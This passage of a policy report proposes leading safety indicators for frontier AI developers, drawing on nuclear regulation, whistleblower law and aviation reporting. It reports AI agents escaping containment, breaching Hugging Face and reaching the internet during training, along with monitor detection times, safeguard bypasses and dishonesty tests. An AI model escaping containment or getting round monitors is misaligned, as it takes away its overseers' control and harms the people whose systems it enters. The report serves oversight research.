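| Concerns about a chilled workplace in 2024 | 10 | 1 |
| People interviewed | About 75 in operations; 12 in other departments | 179, in at least five departments |
| NRC's conclusion | Chilled environment in operations | Adequate environment |

Neither count is likely to be due to chance. If allegations arrived independently at a site that averaged three a year, it would receive ten or more in only about one year in 900. The NRC used the counts to decide where to send interviewers, but through those interviews it found a chilled workplace at only one of the two sites.

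The numbers fell just as sharply afterwards. NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists three allegations at each site in 2025. An official couldn't tell from these figures alone whether St. Lucie's operators had regained confidence in their managers or given up complaining. Follow-up interviews with 29 people in March 2025, most of them from operations, found no new problems, which makes renewed confidence more likely.

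Palisades gives some evidence that allegation counts can rise early. The plant had three allegations in 2024, eight in 2025 and 12 in the first nine months of 2026, and the increase began well before the NRC announced its finding. But Holtec was also preparing the closed plant for restart, and large projects tend to produce more allegations regardless of staff morale. Georgia Power's construction site for two new reactors at Vogtle had 38 allegations in 2021 and four in 2024, when construction was over.

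The NRC considers allegations when it assesses each plant at the end of its yearly oversight cycle, alongside the indicators and inspection findings that feed the Action Matrix. The designers of the oversight process expected that a poor climate for raising concerns would eventually show up in those other results, so they treated it as something that affects every cornerstone and gave it no indicator of its own. An allegation count would also have failed at least two of the agency's criteria for choosing indicators. It would not be a valid sign of performance, because a low count could mean either that the plant is safe or that employees are staying silent. It would also encourage the wrong action, because managers could get a Green rating by intimidating employees who might raise concerns.

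### What protects AI workers who speak up

SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report that they reasonably believe the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct.

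A large developer must also give these employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. It must update whoever made a report every month on the investigation, and show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. The developer should therefore already have a quarterly record from which it could count concerns, but SB 53 doesn't require it to send the count to the state. From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of anonymized and combined employee reports, covering only those that the office itself has reviewed.

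In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an online channel where people can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously if they wish. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report such breaches.

The United States still has no equivalent federal law, but Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who disclose violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could lead to the theft of AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. The last kind of disclosure matters most for frontier AI, because a company can take a serious risk without breaking any law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous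 consent in late September 2026, and that it was still pending on November 5. The bill has support outside Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups behind a letter to the chairman of the committee with jurisdiction over the bill.

A separate draft from two House members would combine whistleblower protections with incident reports and independent audits. It would also override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Depending on the final wording, the draft could add a federal protection but remove some of the state reporting rules that help an employee show that a company has broken a promise.

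### Published channels, open letters and departures

Some developers publicly describe their internal reporting channels. In 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which included an anonymous hotline. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of the same year, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy. These documents show outsiders that a channel exists, but not whether employees trust it.

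OpenAI's policy followed a dispute over its exit agreements. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving the company in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns.

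The letter is good evidence that some staff felt silenced, and it named a cause that the companies could remove. But it is poor evidence of how many felt that way, because people bound by the strictest agreements, or with the most shares to lose, had the strongest reasons not to sign. A company with no signatories could have had contented staff, or staff whose agreements deterred them from signing.

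Departures are even harder to interpret. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody outside the company could prove retaliation in such a case. Outsiders could not rule it out either. A quarterly count of departing safety staff would combine disputed cases like this one with people who left for higher pay at a competitor, so a regulator could learn little from it without confidential exit interviews.

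### Concerns raised inside and outside the company

The number of concerns raised is the simplest indicator and the easiest to misread. Suppose staff at one company raise 60 concerns internally in a year and take two to the regulator, while staff at a second company of the same size raise six internally and take 12 to the regulator. The first company has ten times as many internal reports, but the second has six times as many reports to the regulator, so which company looks worse depends on which reports are counted. The share of concerns taken to the regulator is probably more useful. It is 3% at the first company and 67% at the second, where staff seem to doubt that their managers will listen.

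The two nuclear sites fit this interpretation. At St. Lucie, the operator's program for employee concerns received no complaints of discrimination while the number reaching the NRC rose sharply, and most of the 12 people interviewed outside operations were hesitant to use that program for nuclear safety concerns. At Quad Cities, the internal program was also receiving more safety concerns, and both it and the NRC found a cluster in the same department. Two sites are too few to establish a rule, but a regulator could test the idea easily because it already knows how many people have come to it and would need only the internal total from the company.

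A third company might have three internal concerns and none raised outside. Its share of concerns raised outside is zero, which could mean that staff had little to complain about or that they were afraid to use either channel. Report counts cannot distinguish between these cases because they contain no information about people who did not report.

Differences in record-keeping and workforce would also make it unfair to rank companies by the count, so each company's count is best compared with its own earlier counts. One developer may log every doubt that a researcher types into a safety form, while another logs only formal complaints. The trend also depends on the unit counted, since one allegation can contain several concerns. In 2024 the number of allegations to the NRC fell by 3% and the number of concerns by 12%. The NRC adjusts for the size of a site's workforce, and an AI regulator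 could similarly divide by the number of employees, but the result would still depend on how many of them work on dangerous capabilities and whether the company counts contractors.

### Outcomes and delays

The share of concerns that turn out to be justified can fall because staff have become more willing to speak. Staff who report only when they have proof will mostly be right, while those who report as soon as something seems odd will often be mistaken but will alert the company to real problems earlier. The share also depends on who decides whether a concern is justified. The NRC does this for nuclear plants, whereas an AI developer would be judging complaints about itself.

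In 2024, nuclear operators officially reported 48% of the concerns about deliberate or careless violations that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission received. Such reports often follow an internal inquiry, so they are probably more likely to be substantiated than an individual employee's suspicion. An AI regulator should therefore keep concerns that management passes on separate from those that staff raise.

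Time to resolution is easier to calculate, because it needs only two dates, but a case can end quickly for bad reasons. Of the reactor discrimination concerns in 2024 that met the NRC's test for further action, 74% were still open the following spring, about 22% had ended because the worker withdrew the complaint, and about 4% had ended in some other way. Workers may have withdrawn because they were satisfied or because they were exhausted. A median closing time that included withdrawals would make a company look efficient when its staff had given up. The company should report withdrawals separately. It should also report how many cases have been open for more than 90 days, since a median of closed cases omits those the company is neglecting.

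Findings of retaliation are the most serious of these indicators but the least useful for quarterly reporting. Four months after the end of 2024, the NRC had not confirmed any discrimination complaint from that year, partly because an investigation can take up to a year. It closed all six discrimination complaints at St. Lucie as unsubstantiated, even though its inspectors had confirmed that most operators there would not take nuclear safety concerns to their managers. It sent no chilling effect letters to any plant that year. A regulator that relied on formal findings would therefore have missed the problem at St. Lucie.

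### Asking people who have not complained

An anonymous survey can reach the staff that every other measure leaves out. The question could simply be "If you saw a serious safety problem, would you report it to your manager?", repeated for the internal hotline and the regulator. Asking about each channel separately matters because St. Lucie's staff trusted some channels and not others.

A company-wide average can hide reluctance to report problems in the group where it matters most. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, of whom 100 test models for dangerous capabilities. If 92% of the other staff would report a problem but only 40% of the testers would, the overall figure is (2,900 × 0.92 + 100 × 0.40) ÷ 3,000 = 90%. At St. Lucie, the 12 interviews in engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection suggested that people felt free to raise concerns, but the NRC found the problem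 when it interviewed about 75 people in operations.

Survey results are also uncertain because some employees don't respond. If 60% of staff respond and 90% of them say they would report, the share across the whole company could be anywhere from 54% to 94%, depending on how the rest would have answered. Frightened employees may be among the least likely to fill in a form that their employer distributes. An outside organization should therefore run the survey with the same wording at every company, keep the individual answers and publish the response rate with the result. This would make surveys the most comparable across companies of the five candidates, though staff at one company may be more outspoken than staff at another.

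A survey measures what people expect to do, and some who say they would report safety concerns will not do so. Managers could also press staff to give positive answers before an annual survey. Unannounced interviews by the regulator would help detect this pressure, and they can reveal why trust has fallen, which survey percentages don't show.

### Figures that don't reveal who spoke

The NRC updates six public tables every month that count allegations, including how many it received, how many concerned discrimination and how many it substantiated. It names the reactor sites but leaves out suppliers and most materials companies, whose small workforces would make it easier for employers to identify who complained. The same problem could arise at an AI developer with thousands of employees, because only six of them might know about a particular test. If the developer's report to the regulator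 showed one concern about biological testing in the third quarter, a manager could probably guess who had raised it.

Leaving small numbers out of a report does not always hide them. If a company reports 11 concerns in total and the figures for all departments but one add up to ten, anyone can subtract to find that the last department had one. The safest rule is to report a single company-wide total, without breaking it down by subject or department, and to combine several quarters when the total is below about five.

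| Figure | Can it be routine? | Comparable between companies? | Safe to file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised internally | Yes; large developers in California already brief directors quarterly | No; use each company's own trend | Yes, as a company-wide total with small numbers combined |
| Share substantiated | Yes | No; companies judge differently | Only for larger totals |
| Time to resolution | Yes | Partly, with common rules for opening and closing a case | Yes, as a median over a year |
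| Retaliation findings | Yes, but usually zero and late | Partly; the law and the investigator matter | Rarely; one case can identify one person |
| Willingness to report, by survey | Yearly | Mostly, if an outsider runs it | Yes, for groups of perhaps ten or more respondents |

The regulator needs the details of a retaliation case to investigate it, but it can get them from the worker. Survey results for small safety teams are harder to handle because members of those teams may know the most about a dangerous model and are also the easiest to identify. An outside interviewer could speak to everyone on such a team and give the regulator only a general conclusion, as the NRC did when it described the climate among St. Lucie's operators without naming any of them.

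## Whether the indicators can carry response thresholds

A regulator that receives a survey result or a failure rate every quarter has to decide which values call for action. The NRC sets these thresholds for reactors in advance. It places each one at the edge of the industry's normal range, at the point where a risk model predicts a specified rise in accident risk, or at a limit taken from a license or agreed by experts. Frontier AI has few companies, no accepted risk models and few legal limits, so each method works for fewer indicators than it does for reactors.

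### What counts as normal among five companies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could study about 100 reactors to learn what was normal. A threshold that 95% of companies stay within makes no sense for five frontier AI developers, because each company is 20% of the group.

No company in a group of five could cross a threshold set at the group's average plus two standard deviations. In a group of *n* companies, none can exceed the average by more than (*n* − 1) ÷ √*n* standard deviations, which is 1.79 for a group of five. Suppose four companies' safeguards fail 1% of a common test and the fifth company's fail 50%. The average is 10.8% and the standard deviation is 21.9 points, so the threshold is about 55% and the fifth company stays below it.

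A regulator could instead compare each company with the median of the other four, which is 1% in this example, or with its own past results. Both comparisons need an indicator with a large sample, such as a common safeguard test. If a company's true failure rate is 1% and it is tested on 3,000 independent prompts each quarter, its measured rate will exceed 1.5% by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 quarters.

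The first thresholds should be provisional. In March 2000, after reviewing new historical data, the NRC lowered its threshold for unplanned power changes from eight to six. It also cut the White threshold for lapses in radiation control from more than five to more than two, and counted lapses over four quarters instead of 12.

### Risk models and agreed limits

No candidate indicator yet has a tested link to a probability of harm. Campos and colleagues pair a hacking score with a security level, but only in an example they call fictional. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an association of leading developers, explains that risk estimates for nuclear reactors often use historical failure rates of components. Estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from asking experts. For now, a threshold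 derived from an AI risk model would therefore rest largely on expert judgment.

Developers also measure risk from different starting points. When the Forum wrote, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, while Meta asked whether a model enabled harms that existing tools, including other models, did not. The Forum warns that the second approach allows "risk creep". If each new model is allowed to add 10% to existing risk, seven releases can nearly double it (1.1⁷ = 1.95) without any model exceeding its limit. The Forum objects that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer whose competitors ignore it, but this objection is much weaker if a regulator applies the same baseline to every developer.

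An agreed limit is easier to set because it needs no model or historical data. The NRC relied on professional judgment for the emergency-facilities indicator it introduced in 2025. One prolonged loss of an emergency function in a quarter turns the indicator White, and three turn it Yellow. An AI regulator could similarly set a threshold of one confirmed theft of model weights.

The NRC's coolant indicators turn White at half the legal limit and Yellow at the limit. An indicator based on New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports could similarly turn White when a report is filed after 36 hours and Yellow when one is filed after 72.

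Detection time could also have an agreed limit. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face in the original incident. When a model reached the internet during training in September, an alert came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. A one-hour limit therefore looks achievable. However, these are OpenAI's own figures, and its engineers already knew what had happened in the incident they replayed. Violations planted by an outsider would be a harder test of the monitors.

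The lines in this table are illustrations of what a regulator might try first.

| Indicator | Best available basis | Possible first line |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard failure rate, common test | Other companies' median; own history | Three times the median |
| Safeguard failure rate, live use | None; the estimates are too uncertain | None |
| Reportable incidents | Own history | Depends on the period, as shown below |
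| Near misses | None; a line would reward looking less | None |
| Planted violations caught | Agreed limit | Below 90% |
| Confirmed theft of weights | Agreed limit | One |
| Overdue serious vulnerabilities | Agreed limit | Any more than 30 days overdue |
| Notification time | Legal deadline | Half the deadline, then the deadline |
| Safety-related reversals | None; too few, and a line would discourage them | None |
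| Employee concerns | Own history | A sharp rise or fall, for private inquiry only |
| Willingness to report, by survey | Agreed limit | Below 80% |
| Dangerous-capability score | Risk model, once one exists | None yet |

### One false alarm a year

Suppose each of five companies has two reportable incidents a quarter on average, and five or more in a quarter trigger a review. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of five or more is:

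1 − e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4!) = 1 − 7e⁻² = 5.3%

Five companies reporting quarterly file 20 reports a year, so the regulator should expect 20 × 0.0527 = 1.05 false alarms. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.947²⁰ = 66%.

Other rules produce fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real change. The last two columns show the chance of an alarm if one company's true rate doubles from two to four incidents a quarter at the start of a year.

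| Rule | False alarms a year, five companies | Chance of at least one | Doubling caught within two quarters | Doubling caught within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more in a quarter | 1.05 | 66% | 60% | 84% |
| 8 or more in a half-year | 0.51 | 41% | 55% | 79% |
| 14 or more in a calendar year | 0.17 | 16% | 0% | 73% |
| 16 or more in a calendar year | 0.04 | 4% | 0% | 53% |
| 5 or more in two quarters running | 0.06 | 5% | 15% | 32% |

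The half-year total looks like the best compromise, since it halves the number of false alarms and catches almost as many doublings. Requiring two bad quarters in a row is a poor choice because it misses two-thirds of doublings in the first year. A yearly threshold of 16 incidents gives about as few false alarms and catches more than half of doublings, because it counts every incident, whereas the two-quarter rule ignores a quarter with four incidents. However, the yearly rule cannot raise an alarm before December.

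The NRC has made similar choices. In 2007 it replaced a three-year scram indicator with a one-year indicator to reflect more current performance. But it dropped a proposed six-month threshold for emergency drills because its experts thought there was too little data.

Real alarms would be hard to tell from false ones. If a company's incident rate is double its normal level in one quarterly report out of ten, only about 44% of threshold crossings under the five-incident rule would come from a doubled rate.

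The true false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 5.3%, because one misconfigured test environment can cause several incidents at once. Heavier use would also raise it. If companies used their agents 50% more, they would average three incidents a quarter, and the five-incident rule would produce nearly four alarms a year even though each task was as safe as before. The threshold should therefore rise with use. Adding indicators also makes false alarms more likely. With five independent indicators, each with a 5.3% false-alarm rate, a company would have a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in any given quarter.

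### Thresholds that already exist

The three state laws set no threshold for any of these operating indicators. The EU comes closer to setting one. The safety chapter of its Code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), allows signatories to proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise they must take steps such as restricting the model's release or, where necessary, withdrawing or recalling it. They must also leave a safety margin, for example in case their tests have underestimated the model.

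Each company chooses its own acceptable level of risk. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that writing the criteria down beforehand stops a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. The criteria can still be vague. For example, a template that METR wrote for the Code in 2025 offers this as one unacceptable level: a model that can carry out cyberattacks on its own, as skillfully and on as large a scale as a national government could, for roughly the cost of hiring people or less. Two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model had reached that level.

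xAI had the clearest numerical limits. Its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025), made release depend on "maintaining an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" and "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of whether a model lies under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version with the same limits, calls them "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety. It also objects that xAI played down one coding model's MASK results because few people would use the model as a general assistant, although the limit made no exception for a model's purpose.

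The version that took effect on June 30, 2026 (xAI, 2026) dropped these limits. It refers to risk tiers and safety margins without giving numbers, and bases the final decision partly on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Judgment may well be better than a weak test, but outsiders can no longer check whether xAI has kept to a limit.

OpenAI's policy attached a severe response to its highest threshold for hacking but did not define that threshold with a number. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it worked out further protections. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its model Astra. It paused some training, but began releasing Astra with stronger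 safeguards two days after confirming that it had reached the threshold.

CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. In practice, crossing the threshold led to a delay and restricted access. OpenAI was also rewriting the policy as its models reached these levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There was a good case for revising the policy, since much of it dated from 2023, but the company could not revise a threshold set by a regulator.

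In the newest proposal, made on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for all developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the limits until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behavior. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower value means a more capable model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's values on a logarithmic scale: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began solving open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

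A regulator could use such a limit only if every company ran the same test, but OpenAI's figures come from its private code. Pachocki also acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company's model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing the limit.

### What a crossing should set off

The response should depend on how well the threshold is connected to harm. If every crossing of the five-incident threshold delayed a release by a month, chance alone would cause about a month of delay a year in total across the five companies. The companies would also have a strong reason to dispute every incident. If a crossing required only a written explanation, a false alarm would take up a few days of staff time.

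| Response | Evidence that would justify it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | A reading that is unusual for the company | Eight incidents in a half-year |
| Outside test | An explanation that leaves doubt, or a large gap between companies on a common test | A safeguard failure rate three times the others' median |
| Focused inspection | A broken limit, or several unusual readings in one area | Monitors that miss more than 10% of planted violations |
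| Hold on release | An outsider's confirmation that a protection against grave harm does not work | Agents that repeatedly leave containment undetected in an outside test |

The regulator can move to stronger responses in the table as evidence accumulates. It might ask for an explanation after an indicator is high for one half-year, order a test if the answer is unconvincing, and inspect the company if the test goes badly. It could also impose a partial hold. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to "shut down, throttle or suspend" their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*. Throttling or limiting access would do less damage than a full stop.

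By December 2025, AISI had found a general bypass of the safeguards in every system it had tested, so a rule that put a release on hold whenever testers found one would have stopped every release. How long experts need to find a bypass would be a better trigger, though it would require agreement on a minimum time.

Some events justify a severe response even if they happen only once. OpenAI, for example, stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after one of them reached the internet. One confirmed escape is enough to show that the containment has a flaw.

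### Whether to leave the upper bands blank

The NRC gives several indicators a White band but no Yellow or Red one. It set no upper bands for unplanned power changes and safety-system failures because those indicators "could not be directly tied to risk data". It still kept both indicators because they had matched plant performance well and it considered them early signs of trouble in more serious measures. The emergency and radiation-safety indicators have no Red band because the NRC had no risk basis for linking any value to a mandatory shutdown.

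An AI regulator that copied this practice would leave almost every upper band blank, and a company whose safeguards failed 40% of a test might receive the same color as one just over the threshold. A company already over the threshold would also have less reason to keep its results from getting worse.

Copying it is still right for automatic responses, because a Red threshold with no tie to risk would force the regulator either to halt a release on a guess or to ignore its own rule. Companies would soon learn which to expect. Without such a threshold, the regulator can still treat a 40% failure rate as more urgent than a 4% one by sending testers the same week. It can also escalate when a problem persists, as the NRC does when a plant has two White results in one cornerstone for five or more quarters.

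The NRC can leave upper bands blank because its inspectors can issue Yellow and Red findings. California, New York and Illinois collect summaries from developers but have no comparable inspectors, and Illinois's auditors will assess compliance rather than risk. Until someone has the access and authority to make a serious finding, a blank upper band would leave nobody responsible for identifying the worst cases.

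## Publishing the indicators or submitting them in confidence

Publishing the figures would partly make up for the lack of inspectors, because journalists, researchers and competitors could look for the worst cases too. It could also show criminals which company has the weakest safeguards.

SB 53 contains arguments for both publication and confidentiality. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), begins with findings that greater transparency can "advance accountability, competition, and public trust". It ends by explaining that the public may not see some of the reports companies file because disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

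### What publication and secrecy each achieve

When a company publishes an indicator, customers and investors can compare it with last quarter's figure and put pressure on the company before any official acts. Outsiders can also check the company's account. Without the public earlier draft, Stelling and colleagues could not have shown that xAI had dropped its hacking thresholds. Publication also lets people see when the regulator fails to act. At the Millstone nuclear plant, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had received an unusual number of allegations for years before it responded forcefully.

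Companies have good reasons to want some figures kept confidential. Competitors could see from a count of agent-hours how heavily a developer relies on its own agents. Even if the developer publishes only its incident count and incident rate, anyone can calculate the agent-hours by dividing the count by the rate. For example, 12 incidents at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 agent-hours means 600,000 agent-hours.

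Rankings can also mislead, because a company with better monitoring reports more of its incidents. They can lead organizations to avoid difficult cases, too. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery in the early 1990s, surgery shifted toward healthier patients and sicker patients did worse. An AI developer ranked on its agents' misbehavior could similarly stop running the difficult tests that reveal it.

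Publishing some figures would help attackers more than publishing others. Anyone with an account can try a jailbreak, so publishing how often jailbreaks succeed gives attackers little information they couldn't get in an afternoon. It is harder for them to find out how many employees can copy the model weights, or how long the company takes to notice an intruder.

### What nuclear power publishes and withholds

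The NRC posts indicator results on its website every quarter, except for security, where it withholds both the results and the current description of the indicator. According to the NRC, this keeps potentially useful information from "a possible adversary". It also means outsiders can't tell whether the indicator has ever left Green, or whether the agency responded well if it did.

A third set of judgments stays largely within the industry. Nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. The public doesn't see the grades, but the industry's chief executives do. A poor grade can hurt an executive's reputation among them and raise the plant's insurance premium. Plant staff can speak frankly to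 visitors who do the same job elsewhere.

In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold safety reports that a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, had requested. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had given the agency the reports voluntarily, on condition that it not release them. The court protected information that a company volunteers if the company would not normally make it public. Because the ruling applied to voluntary reports, it would not automatically cover figures that a law required AI developers to file.

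Private pressure has limits, and it can take a regulator with legal powers to force a change. INPO repeatedly criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, with little effect. The owner replaced its leaders only after the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. According to the NRC, the two bodies work under a memorandum of agreement, which the Commission told its staff to review after an assessment due in December 2028.

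### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes the names before it shares any report. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, provided the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. NASA's Aviation Safety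 Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

That is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes to a recipient who can't punish them. It doesn't show how much of the candor comes from confidentiality and how much from protection against penalties, because pilots get both. NASA also warns researchers not to use the number of reports on a problem to estimate how common it is, because people choose whether to report. The system is therefore a poor source of indicators, though it is useful for discovering hazards.

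Pilots also report as individuals, whereas AI developers would report as companies. A closer comparison is the flight data that airlines collect, which can show how often crews approach a runway too fast. Under a 2001 rule, the FAA does not use data from approved programs to punish airlines or pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines share aggregated results without identifying crews. An AI regulator could make a similar promise about near misses while still penalizing a company that hid a serious incident.

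### What the AI laws keep from the public

Under SB 53, whether information must be published depends on which document it appears in. Companies must publish their frameworks and transparency reports, but they may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act doesn't require them to send that version to the state.

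Incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act. Only staff with "a specific need to know" may see the quarterly internal-use summaries. The same safeguard failure rate would therefore be public if a company published it in a system card but confidential if it appeared only in a quarterly summary.

California officials may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries, California's closest equivalent to a quarterly return.

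New York's rules are similar, according to the text published by the New York State Senate, but the state office may also share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. The act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from freedom-of-information requests but doesn't name any other quarterly figures. If DIGIT required a set of indicators and wanted to keep them confidential, it would have to make them part of the internal-use summary or rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the financial services department's rulemaking power as broad, and the act mentions publication as well as reporting, so the office could probably specify in the rule which figures to make public.

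Both states will also produce yearly reports with anonymized, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. California's first report is due to the legislature on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's reports begin a year later and may include anything else the office "deems relevant to frontier model safety", which could cover indicator results.

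The EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that developers give them. Under the Code of Practice, signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The necessity condition gives companies considerable room to decide that a particular figure need not be published.

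California's stated reason for secrecy mostly concerns ongoing incidents. Publishing a count of last year's repaired failures would rarely compromise the response to an incident, so that reason supports delaying the publication of many figures more than withholding them permanently.

### What investors would learn

A developer that sells shares to the public must also follow the disclosure rules in securities law, but Anthropic began that process in confidence. It first submitted a confidential draft of its initial public offering (IPO) filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), then filed the public version on October 26, 2026. In that filing, 93 of the 335 pages cover risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, used 38 of more than 250 pages in its own filing for risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks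 spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Anthropic warns investors in its IPO filing that its safeguards may be bypassed, become outdated or be accidentally disabled. The filing also describes a September 2025 case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 targets and got into a few, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company cites its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do.

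A regulator can learn little from such warnings about whether the danger is rising. "Safeguards may be circumvented" is true whether the safeguards fail 0.1% of the time or 40%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls these filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate", though he thinks some parts deserve close attention. He also argues that Anthropic plays down the danger. The number of pages a company devotes to risk may depend as much on how cautious its lawyers are as on how safe its models are.

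However, a general warning can become misleading once a company knows more. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Alphabet had described privacy failures only as a possibility after discovering one in its Google+ social network. A listed AI developer whose safeguard failure rate had jumped might face a similar claim if it warned only that safeguards "may" fail. Filing the figure confidentially with a regulator would not protect the company from such a claim, and the filing would be evidence that it knew about the increase.

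The claim would succeed only if the figure mattered to investors. CBS News reports that Anthropic's expected value exceeds $1 trillion. An incident that cost the company $50 million would be less than 0.005% of that, even if it did serious damage to a small business whose systems an agent had entered. The standard also varies between developers. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and xAI to SpaceX, so investors would weigh an AI failure against a much larger business. Securities law will probably lead developers to disclose their largest failures, but it won't produce quarterly rates that can be compared across developers.

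If a listed company chooses to publish a safety metric, SEC guidance from 2020 would help readers interpret it. In that guidance, the SEC asks companies to define the performance metrics they report, explain how they calculate them and disclose any important change in method.

### Why removing the names is not enough

Removing names protects a pilot who reports to NASA because there are hundreds of thousands of other pilots. It gives AI developers far less protection when a state publishes figures for only five of them. For example, anyone who had followed the news would recognize OpenAI in a summary that described agents breaking into a company that hosts AI models.

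Publishing only a total can also reveal a company's count. Suppose five developers have 60, 25, 3, 1 and 1 incidents, and the state publishes only the total of 90. The second developer can subtract its own 25 and see that the other four had 65 between them. If it knows that one competitor runs far more agents than the rest, it can guess 65 for that competitor and be only five too high. If four of the five publish their own counts, anyone can calculate the fifth. Statistical agencies often suppress a total when it has too few contributors or when one contributor accounts for most of it. Under such rules, a state might have almost nothing to publish.

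Totals can also hide a rise in incidents at a single company, which the public needs to know about. If four companies each cut their incidents from 10 to 6 while a fifth rises from 10 to 22, the total falls from 50 to 46 even though the fifth company's count has more than doubled. Naming the companies and choosing carefully which figures to release would be more informative than publishing totals, and more honest about how little anonymity is possible.

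### Who should see each figure

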